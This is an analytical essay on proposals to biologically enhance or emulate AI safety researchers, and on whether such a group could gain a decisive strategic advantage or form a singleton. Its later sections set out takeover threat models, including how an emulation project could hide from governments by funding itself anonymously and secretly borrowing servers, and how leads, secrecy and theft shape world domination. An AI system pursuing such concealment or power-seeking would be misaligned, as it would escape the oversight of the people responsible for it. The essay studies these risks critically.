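# Enhanced or Emulated AI Safety Researchers and Decisive Strategic Advantage

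## The proposal and the power it might create

Some people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence want to make a few researchers far more capable than any scientist alive, so that they can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. They propose to do this through biological enhancement or brain emulation. Biological enhancement raises a living person's cognitive ability through genetic changes, drugs or implants. Brain emulation runs software, also called an upload or an em, that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Neither method yet works well enough to produce such a researcher. If one did, its first users could work out things that nobody else could, and the ability that solves alignment might also let them outmanoeuvre governments, companies and everyone else.

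### Who wants enhanced researchers, and why

The best-known advocates of this proposal are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research and made an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI its main policy goal. In a footnote, it added that Yudkowsky and Soares both believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, but should instead pursue cognitive enhancement, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Other MIRI staff had different levels of hope.

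The proposal begins with a halt because artificial general intelligence might arrive before alignment is solved. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median guess was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that even researchers who had already been enhanced would need many years, or decades, to work on alignment. By the end of the following year, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments together suspended frontier AI research. Soares had also argued for switching to enhancement because regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume work on AI, whereas he thought emulation and enhancement carried far lower risks and had clearer criteria for success.

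Yudkowsky and Soares gave the fullest version of the case with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that alignment is probably solvable but that present-day humans cannot tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. They compare this to the position of the alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Asking an AI to do the work does not help, they argue, because an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might do better, because such people might catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting unworkable ideas to work. They also describe humans as "pre-aligned", since the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motives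 as the rest.

On this argument, safety research needs better judgement, which more hours of ordinary judgement would not supply. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a dialogue between two members of that community, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that non-upgraded researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update disagreed, arguing that unenhanced people might still succeed because so few had tried. By the commenter's count, only ten to twenty people had ever taken original approaches to alignment, many of them with the same background assumptions. The commenter also noted that physicists searched for the ether for decades before Einstein dropped the idea. The objection has some weight, since a field that small has hardly tested the limits of human ability, but it gives no positive reason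 to expect success.

A second version of the proposal emphasizes speed. In 2023, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) gave a short talk on what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) records his discussion of the plan with Anders Sandberg, co-author of a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. The host raised the strategic argument that, instead of slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, one could "simply" run the researchers faster. The host also thought that a mind of human origin might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. If Yudkowsky's guess about the hundred years is right, though, speed alone would help little, and the uploads would also have to become wiser.

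The group would face different rivals in the two versions. Uploads racing against AI companies would compete with AI systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that enhanced humans would lose such a race. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they compare the attempt to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Their own plan gives the enhanced researchers years or decades under a halt. The worry about the group's power is most serious in this version, because no advanced AI would be more powerful than the group. But a coalition of governments strong enough to enforce the halt would still be a formidable rival.

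The proposals begin with a few people partly because the early methods will be scarce and risky. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* also presents its speakers' own circle as among the best candidates to go first. It describes how volunteers might try the techniques before they are used on leading alignment researchers such as Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and it lists emulating the brains of top alignment researchers among possible megaprojects. Trust is another reason to start small. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who start out "visibly altruistic and charitable", whose intelligence rises only slowly, and who work in a well-designed institution. These conditions are easier to meet for a handful of people than for a population.

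Advocates do not always propose a small group, however. Yudkowsky and Soares write of "a crack team" of supergeniuses in one place and of "a large number of upgraded researchers" in another. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by tsvibt, makes a case for human intelligence amplification (HIA) that needs no team at all. Its core idea is that smarter people are more empowered, that more empowerment brings more abundance, and that abundance weakens the motive to build dangerous AI. This kind of empowerment looks benign when it is spread across a society, but the same link between intelligence and power becomes worrying when only a dozen people are enhanced.

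### How far the two methods have come

Biological enhancement would have to produce large gains in intelligence to serve the purpose. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, "strong" amplification means something like 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius or a genius to the world-class level. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* uses Algernon's law to explain why such gains are hard to get. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably would not have improved reproductive fitness. So a simple change that raises intelligence should either have a drawback or be one that evolution could not have made. One way around the law is to select more strongly than nature did.

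In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, opened a grant round for human self-enhancement and planned to give out $2–4 million, a very small sum for a technology on which some people rest their hopes for the species. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), tsvibt, one of the fund's recommenders, reviewed the options and favoured reprogenetics, which lets parents make genomic choices for their future children, over the other routes. It copies nature by relying on genetic variants that already go with high measured ability. Gene editing in adult brains still lacks a good way to deliver the edits, and it may have little effect because the brain's developmental windows have closed. Neuralink, the brain-implant company, seems to be on a good commercial path, but tsvibt did not see how implants would reach much larger numbers of connections or greatly amplify intelligence.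 Yudkowsky and Soares call the whole technology "still in its infancy".

Reprogenetics, the most promising biological method, therefore cannot enhance anyone now alive. A child conceived in 2027, for example, would turn 25 in the early 2050s. The method would also naturally produce gifted children in many families, with aims of their own, rather than a team. A small enhanced group is a much better fit for adult enhancement, which has the weakest evidence behind it.

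Brain emulation starts from a dead brain. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a procedure in which technicians freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices. Image-processing software then reconstructs a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and how strong those connections are, and a computer runs the map using models of how each element behaves. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on AI strategy, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the map of one brain at roughly two petabytes of data.

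Progress so far has been on much smaller animals. According to the memo, the most advanced whole-organism simulation is of the worm *C. elegans*. It reproduces basic movement but cannot learn, and it does not copy any individual worm. Researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly in 2024 but have not yet completed one for a mouse. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The report identifies experimental data as the bottleneck, because nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at single-neuron resolution. For animals with under a million neurons, faithful emulation may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most.

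The estimated dates for human emulation are later. Max Schons, who led the report, optimistically estimated that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He allowed for an error of 20 to 50 years on the human date. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists contributed to the report, also puts human emulation a few decades away. A known weak point of Davidad's plan is that it depends on reading the types and densities of many different proteins in the neurons' membranes, which the shape of the cells may not reveal. One participant in the 2023 dialogue put the chance that these proteins would be a blocker at about 70%.

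According to the memo, an emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre AI chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, to run at no more than about five times the speed of a living brain. At those prices, running ten emulations all year would cost between about $1.8 billion and $7 billion, so the first group would be small and would depend on whoever paid for it. The memo also finds that most existing work leaves out the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably stay coherent but drift from the original person, much as chronic drug use changes someone's learning, emotional control and personality. This weakens the claim that an upload would keep its human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares make that claim about modestly enhanced people, where it is more plausible because those people keep their own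 brains.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The standard is relative, and the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An enhanced group's power must therefore be compared with everything the rest of the world could use against it at the time, including armies and computers.

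*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and could take the form of a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a "transcending upload", a person who comes to dominate the world after their mind is copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence. He also considers an elite group whose decisive technological advantage lets it form a singleton.

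A decisive strategic advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other. An agent may hold the advantage and decline to use it, leaving the world with many governments. A singleton may also arise without anyone dominating anyone else. Bostrom mentions civilisations that converge on the same values, and a moral code that becomes universal because people benefit from following it.

A research lead, wealth and political influence are lesser advantages that are easy to confuse with a decisive one. Einstein had a research lead when he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, but it gave him no command over other physicists, who could read his papers. Wealth is vulnerable to force. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group session on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have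 its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing the world's resources. Political influence works only through other people's decisions. MIRI's chief executive took part in a US Senate forum on AI in 2023, but MIRI still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, is a harder case. Joshua Fox, another participant in the session, suggested that the United States might have dominated the world had it used its first bombs on Soviet cities without restraint. A commenter called Lumifer doubted this, arguing that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. Lumifer's doubt seems well placed, since a monopoly is only temporary if a rival can outlast it. Grace made a point that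 matters more for enhanced researchers, which is that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group within the project would have found it hard to do the same. Although the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew how to build the bomb, it belonged to the American state.

### The argument in five premises

The worry that enhanced or emulated safety researchers would end up with irresistible power rests on five claims:

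1. The group's cognitive lead, meaning the gap between what it can work out in a given calendar time and what everyone else can, is large.
2. The lead lasts, and the group turns it into power.
3. The group acts as one.
4. Its purpose calls for using that power.
5. Good intentions do not reliably limit it.

The risk that enhanced or emulated safety researchers would gain and misuse a decisive strategic advantage depends on several conditions, any of which could fail while the others hold. Their lead may be modest if enhancement produces people only slightly better than today's best scientists and emulations run only a few times faster than a human brain. Even a large lead may be lost if others copy the technique or the funder switches off the machines. The members may fall out, as brilliant colleagues often do, although copies of a single person might hold together better. Carl Shulman, who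 has written on the social effects of emulation, calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. A united group might complete its work by publishing a proof, without needing a pivotal act, which is an action that greatly improves the strategic situation around advanced AI, typically by ending the danger that someone builds an unaligned system. The members might also stay decent and not abuse whatever power they gained.

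Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate the proposal, call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab, but think the problem is tractable under the conditions they set on character, pace and institutions. MIRI's history is another reason for caution. Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later concluded that he had been completely wrong. The present proposal rests on a weaker assumption, that people who start with decent motives keep them as they become smarter, but this also needs evidence.

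Whether the group has a decisive strategic advantage depends on the size of its lead, what it can turn that lead into, and how united it is. Its purpose and intentions affect whether it would use the advantage. A group with no need for power could therefore still hold it, and everyone else would be relying on the group's restraint. The full argument requires all five claims to be true, which is demanding even when each looks likely. As an illustration, if each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. That would still be an alarming chance of something as hard to reverse as world domination.

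## How far ahead a few enhanced minds could get

The first premise is that the group's cognitive lead would be large. A group can get such a lead by running its minds faster than other people's, by running more of them, or by having minds that think better. Minds that think better can see things that ordinary researchers would miss, no matter how many there were or how long they worked.

Biological enhancement improves only the quality of thinking, and does so slowly. An enhanced person still has one brain, which works at the usual pace and needs sleep, and reprogenetics, the most promising method, starts with children who have not yet been conceived. Emulation makes researchers faster and more numerous, to an extent that depends on the available hardware. It adds little quality at first, because a faithful copy thinks no better than the original, though the operators could choose exceptional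 people to scan and might later alter the emulated brains. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange in which Yudkowsky listed as a drawback of emulation that such alterations would be difficult without superhuman intelligence to guide them.

### Twenty researchers, emulated or enhanced

An invented example shows how much more research time emulation could provide than biological enhancement. Suppose a project scans twenty researchers, makes 50 copies of each and runs all 1,000 minds at 100 times normal speed for six months. Each mind lives through 50 subjective years, for a total of 50,000 researcher-years. Twenty biologically enhanced people working for ten years provide 200. The table adds a second emulation project, which uses the same amount of hardware to run more copies at a lower speed.

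| Illustrative group | Minds | Speed-up | Calendar time | Years each mind works | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast emulations | 1,000 | 100 | 6 months | 50 | 50,000 |
| Slower emulations | 20,000 | 5 | 6 months | 2.5 | 50,000 |
| Biologically enhanced people | 20 | 1 | 10 years | 10 | 200 |

Each emulation project needs enough hardware to run 100,000 brains in real time. By the figures in the 2026 memo on emulation and AI strategy, each would need 200 to 800 million H100 chips and would spend roughly $1.8 trillion to $7 trillion in six months. The faster project would also need a different kind of machine, because the memo's hardware cannot run emulations much faster than five times normal speed. In a guest post for the 2008 debate, the economist James Miller imagined a first emulation that needed ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, so it would have no lead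 in speed. The example of the two projects therefore describes a mature technology whose costs have already fallen a great deal.

Even 50,000 researcher-years is not much on a world scale, since the world's several million scientists do that much work in under a week. But those scientists are spread over thousands of subjects, whereas the emulations could all work on one. Their output would be enormous compared with that of the tiny field of alignment research, though it might not be compared with that of the AI companies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. By a similar count, the fast emulations are equivalent to 100,000. A halt to AI development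 would therefore do a lot to preserve the group's lead.

### Why researcher-years do not simply add up

Fifty people cannot do in a day what one person does in fifty days if each day's work depends on the day before. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this aspect of time "serial causal depth". He points out that Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, which suggests that its most valuable discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. He also thinks science has gained far more from extra decades than from extra scientists, though he admits that the sociology of science is not his field. If he is right, the fast emulations in the table are much better placed than the slower ones, despite the identical totals, because they can build one idea on another for 50 years instead of two and a half.

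Economists often represent the losses from parallel work by raising research effort to a power below one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for such a penalty in their model of AI research. Suppose a team's useful output grows only with the square root of its size, while speeding everybody up carries no penalty. The fast emulations then achieve as much as one person working alone for about 1,580 years, compared with about 350 years for the slower emulations and 45 for the enhanced people. This puts the fast emulations about 35 times ahead of the enhanced people, compared with 250 times in the raw totals.

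Copies might duplicate even more effort than this. Fifty copies of one person start with the same hunches and gaps in knowledge, so they are liable to try the same ideas and overlook the same errors. In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky worried about uploads "all slowly going insane in the same way". Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects copies to diverge, which would reduce the duplication but might also weaken their loyalty to one another. But copying has one clear advantage over hiring. One emulation can study a subject for several subjective years, and the project can then copy the trained mind a thousand times, whereas a university has to teach every student separately.

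Fatigue is another problem. Fifty years is longer than most careers, and the fast emulations would spend it among the same thousand colleagues. A reply from outside that took a day would reach them after more than three months of their own time. The project could restart tired minds from a state saved when they were rested, but they would forget whatever they had learned since then, except what they could pick up from notes. Frequent restarts would keep everyone rested but would interrupt the long, cumulative thinking that makes speed valuable.

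Numbers also can't always make up for quality. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have individually, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that one excellent brain can beat thousands of brains that have to communicate by talking. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which he says substantially weakens the evidence.

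It is hard to say how much there is to gain from brains better than the best human ones. A sceptic can argue that humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because there are more of us and language lets us pool what we know. If language and abstract thought were thresholds we have already crossed, improving individual brains further might bring much less. Yudkowsky replies that many people try and fail to understand linear algebra, so ability still varies in ways that matter, and he doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. His reply shows that some minds can do things others can't, but nobody has data on what another 30 or 50 IQ points would add at the very top.

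The uncertainty matters most for biological enhancement, whose only advantage is the quality of its researchers. Each enhanced person would have to do the work of 250 ordinary researchers to match the fast emulations' total. But the total amount of work may be the wrong measure for alignment. If Yudkowsky is right that ordinary researchers would fail even with a hundred years, a thousand fast ones would fail too, but twenty better ones might succeed.

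### A lead that feeds on itself

Emulated researchers could also work on the emulation software, reducing the hardware that each of them needs. The project could then run more researchers on the same machines, and they would improve the software faster still. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, sketched a model of this loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of standardised researcher-years already spent on improving the emulation. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Efficiency depends on knowledge, so knowledge grows as

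ds/dt = h · e(s)

The post gives no formula for e(s), and one of its readers asked for an explanation in equations. A power law makes the behaviour easier to see. It is an illustration added here and is not part of Shulman's model:

e(s) = a · s^k

Here a is a constant, and k measures how strongly knowledge raises efficiency, so that 1% more knowledge gives about k% more researchers per unit of hardware. If k equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2/(a·h) years. For any other k, starting from an initial stock s₀, the solution is

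s(t) = [s₀^(1−k) + (1−k)·a·h·t]^(1/(1−k))

When k is below 1, knowledge keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is above 1, each doubling is quicker, and the formula reaches infinity after s₀^(1−k)/((k−1)·a·h) years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must stop applying before then. The next table shows the results for s₀ = 1 and a·h = 1 per year, and then for ten times the hardware.

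| k | Knowledge after one year | Knowledge after one year with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 (infinite after two years) | infinite after about ten weeks |

Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast. At k = 1, for example, the doubling time falls from about eight months to under four weeks. But extra hardware does not change k, so growth that was slowing down will still slow down. This is true whatever form e(s) takes, because h only rescales time.

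Shulman made a stronger claim, that diminishing returns might cancel the gains when the hardware base is small, while a large base would produce an intelligence explosion. His equation alone does not support this. The claim is more plausible if human engineers also contribute a steady amount L, so that ds/dt = L + h·e(s). With little hardware, the humans do most of the work and progress continues at their pace. With a lot of hardware, the emulations do most of the work and the feedback begins to matter. Whether progress then accelerates still depends on k, but even without acceleration, a tenfold speedup may be enough to alarm a rival working at human speed.

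Nobody has measured k for emulation software, and the nearest evidence comes from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three patterns from an elasticity that plays the role of k. By its rough calculation, AI progress would accelerate on its own if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. It estimates that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising.

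Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates for a future in which AI does all the research. In three areas of AI, the estimated returns to research effort, a quantity close to k, are between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about 18 months. Emulation is more like this second case, because an emulated researcher could do any mental work the original person could.

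Emulation software may improve less, however, because it has to keep reproducing a particular brain, which gives engineers less freedom to redesign it. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and further savings to be hard to find, so growth would surge and then slow. Some of those savings would be needed to make emulation affordable. Shulman's scenario begins when an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, but the memo's prices work out at $4,000 to $16,000 per subjective hour. A safety group that spends years making emulations cheaper would also have less time for alignment, though it might decide that the investment was worthwhile.

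### Hanson's objection about opportunity cost

Hanson doubted that the first project to make cheap emulations, or "ems", would have any advantage in improving them. In the debate he argued that profits from ems are simply wealth, and anyone with wealth can invest in research. Yudkowsky answered that whoever had the cheapest ems would also get the cheapest research done. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost. Yudkowsky did not see the connection, and replied that the leading project would get its emulated researchers "wholesale instead of retail", an advantage that would compound.

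Hanson then explained that the cost of using a product yourself is what you could have earned by selling or renting it to others. For example, if an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and would earn $100 an hour from customers, a project that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $100 an hour. A rival would pay the same amount to hire that engineer, so owning the software doesn't make research cheaper. Hanson added that if buying from yourself at cost were such a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to do it. In practice, he said, conglomerates are usually less efficient than the smaller firms they could be split into.

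Shulman replied that the leading project would be the only one that knew how to make cost-effective ems, so it would get far more research for its money than rivals who had to hire humans. It would also have good reason not to sell the technology, because it would lose sole control of it. Miller pointed out that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow all the money it needed, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman agreed, but only if lenders could rely on contracts and governments did not seize the technology.

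Hanson's argument works well against a company that rents out its ems. It is weaker against a safety group, which would probably keep its researchers off the market to protect its secrecy. The group's funder would have to cover the lost income, but rivals could not hire those researchers at any price. Rivals could borrow money to hire more human staff, but that would not get them 50 years of thinking in six months. Hanson's argument therefore does not undermine the group's lead while the design stays secret, though he did not expect it to stay secret for long.

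Hanson also cited the case of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically productive, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

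Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how directly a group's output improves its own abilities. Better emulation software would give the project more or faster researchers, while Engelbart's tools didn't change his engineers' brains. That difference is real, but Hanson's point about small insights still counts against a closed group, because a thousand copies of twenty people have less varied experience than an industry does.

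### Work that has to wait

Fast minds still have to wait for experiments to finish, and this limits how much their speed is worth. Let f be the share of a job, measured by the time it takes at ordinary speed, that must wait on the physical world, and let v be the speed-up of the thinking. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/v)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work has to wait and the minds run 1,000 times faster, the work as a whole goes only about 10 times faster, and even infinitely fast minds could not exceed 10. The fast emulations in the example run at 100 times normal speed, so in six months they would make 50 years' progress if none of the work had to wait. They would make about 25 years' progress if 1% of it had to wait, about four and a half if a tenth did, and about one if half did.

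The value of f varies widely between fields. Yudkowsky notes that high-energy physicists wait for particle accelerators and astronomers wait for telescopes, so astronomers would gain little from thinking faster. Mathematics, by contrast, depends almost entirely on thinking. Most laboratories shut down at night, which he takes as a sign that researchers limit their progress more than instruments do. But this evidence concerns researchers at ordinary speed. If a laboratory's instruments sit idle for half the day, its researchers could work at most twice as fast before they had to wait for the instruments.

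A clever group could also reduce f by getting more out of existing data, choosing its experiments better and spending money on faster instruments. Yudkowsky compares fast minds to a civilisation "trapped in a box with slow Internet access", which would use its limited contact with the world very carefully. He concedes that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so the waiting would shrink only gradually.

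Recent research gives some idea of how much experiments matter in AI, though the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how far research labour could replace computing power, which they measured as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

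The first model, which counted total research compute, gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second, which counted how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, gave one indistinguishable from zero. If the first result is right, a huge increase in research labour could greatly speed up AI progress, but if the second is right, it would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

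Neither figure deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and it assumes that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but Whitfill and Wu themselves say that changes in the ratio over time could badly distort their second result. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

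Economic models of automated research are often more optimistic than the bottleneck formula, but not all of them account for experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Emulation would help here because it would automate every mental task at once, but it would not make a slow experiment finish sooner. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves experimental compute for later work. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential.

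The size of the lead in alignment depends on the kind of work required. If the solution is mostly mathematics, f is small and a fast group could get decades ahead of everyone else within months. If the group has to test its ideas by training large AI systems, it will spend most of its time waiting. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, which is at least 25 subjective years for a mind running at 100 times normal speed. A halt on AI development would protect the group from AI rivals, but it might also forbid such runs and so deprive the group of its most useful experiments. Building weapons and factories would also take time, however quickly the group could design them.

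## Whether the lead would last and turn into power

While the group is building what it has designed, its rivals have time to catch up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judges whether a lead is big enough by comparing how long the leader's takeoff lasts, from human-level machine intelligence to strongly superhuman intelligence, with how far behind the nearest rival is. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is several months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, and none gets far enough ahead to dictate to the others.

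An enhanced group might never become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, but the test still applies if "takeoff" means the time from the group's first working minds to the point when nobody outside the group could stop it.

A rival that starts before the leader has finished may still end up far behind. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year and a leader with a six-month head start. People do most of the work of improving the system for the first nine months, then the system does most of it and progress is explosive for the last three. When the leader finishes, its rival is only six months in and has three more slow months before its own progress becomes explosive. A group whose emulations improve their own software could widen its lead in this way if growth does accelerate.

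### How long rivals usually take

Bostrom estimated the lags in six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The last two columns of the table, added here as illustrations, show how many years an emulation running at 100 times normal speed would live through during each lag, and how many years' worth of progress it would make if a tenth of its work had to wait on the physical world.

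| Technology | Lag (months) | Years lived at 100 times normal speed | Years' progress if a tenth of the work waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 | 408 | 37 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 | 300 | 28 |
| Satellite launch | 4 | 33 | 3 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 | 8 | under 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 | 33 | 3 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 | 500 | 46 |

A lead of a few months could therefore allow decades of thought but only a few years of engineering. Hardware matters just as much, because it limits how fast the emulations run. Bostrom describes a project with a six-month lead whose emulations run 100,000 times faster than a living brain. They would have fifty thousand years to think about AI safety before any competing emulations appeared. At five times normal speed, roughly the limit of the hardware in the 2026 memo, they would have two and a half years.

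Secrets have sometimes lasted much longer. China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed the technique. But ideas now travel faster, and Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a closer parallel to AI than silk or rockets. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Fast minds would excel at this kind of work, but the lead did not bring the cryptographers political power.

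Copying the leader usually helps a rival, but one that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. Bostrom compares such a rival to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to be sheltered by the rider in front. Even a rival that watches the leader closely might need months to switch to its approach. In Grace's reading group, a commenter called Larks questioned this delay, asking why a rival with the leader's code couldn't just run it. The objection is especially strong for emulations, because a thief who copied one would also have a copy of a researcher who understood the design.

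### Leaks, theft and seizure

Hanson argued in the 2008 debate that the first successful emulation project would be at most about a year ahead. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail, but news of a success would draw enormous investment into the remaining groups. He could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought these groups would not have to start from scratch. The leader would also want to sell its emulations, even at the risk of more leaks, because the revenue would be large.

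On this view, the winners might become very rich, and a leading nation might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but nobody would take over the world. Hanson thought that self-interest would also discourage the rich and powerful from wanton destruction, as it always had. He attributed the vast leads in history, such as that of humans over other animals, to the losers' inability to copy the winners. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could learn from them.

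Shulman replied that organisations such as Google, the hedge fund Renaissance and the world's militaries often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He said the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but was more successful against the Nazis. So secrecy depends partly on whether staff support the project's aims. That favours a safety group, which would choose people for their shared purpose, over a company that chose them for their earning power.

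However, secrecy would depend on the engineers who built the scanners, wrote the software and ran the data centres, as well as on the scanned researchers. Much of the method would probably also be public before the last step, since today's small field publishes its results. A group that became secretive only when success was near would therefore protect only the final improvements.

Stealing an emulation would be hard but not impossible. The map of one brain would take up two petabytes and need almost three weeks to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second, which gives a careful security team time to notice. An insider could instead smuggle the map out on about a hundred large hard disks. The thief would then need at least 10,000 advanced chips to run the emulation, so the most likely thief is a government or a very large company. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter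 Eckersley and Anders Sandberg tied much of the risk to computer security. They argued that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They also thought that emulation would be safer if it came early, because processors would be slower and the transition more gradual.

Governments might seize the project. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands, since it could push wages below subsistence and upset the military balance. He thought a president would be less likely to do that than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. To stay independent, a project would have to hide. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* suggests that it could fund itself by having its emulations write books and computer games, then selling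 them online through an existing company without mentioning who made them. The project could also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their servers.

An emulation project would be harder to hide than an AI project. Bostrom notes that emulation needs a great deal of physical equipment and would probably advance by visible steps, so intelligence agencies would have more to observe and more time to observe it. They might still miss the project's importance. It took the efforts of several physicists, and finally a letter signed by Einstein, to interest President Roosevelt in the atomic bomb, and he remained sceptical even after the Manhattan Project had reached full size.

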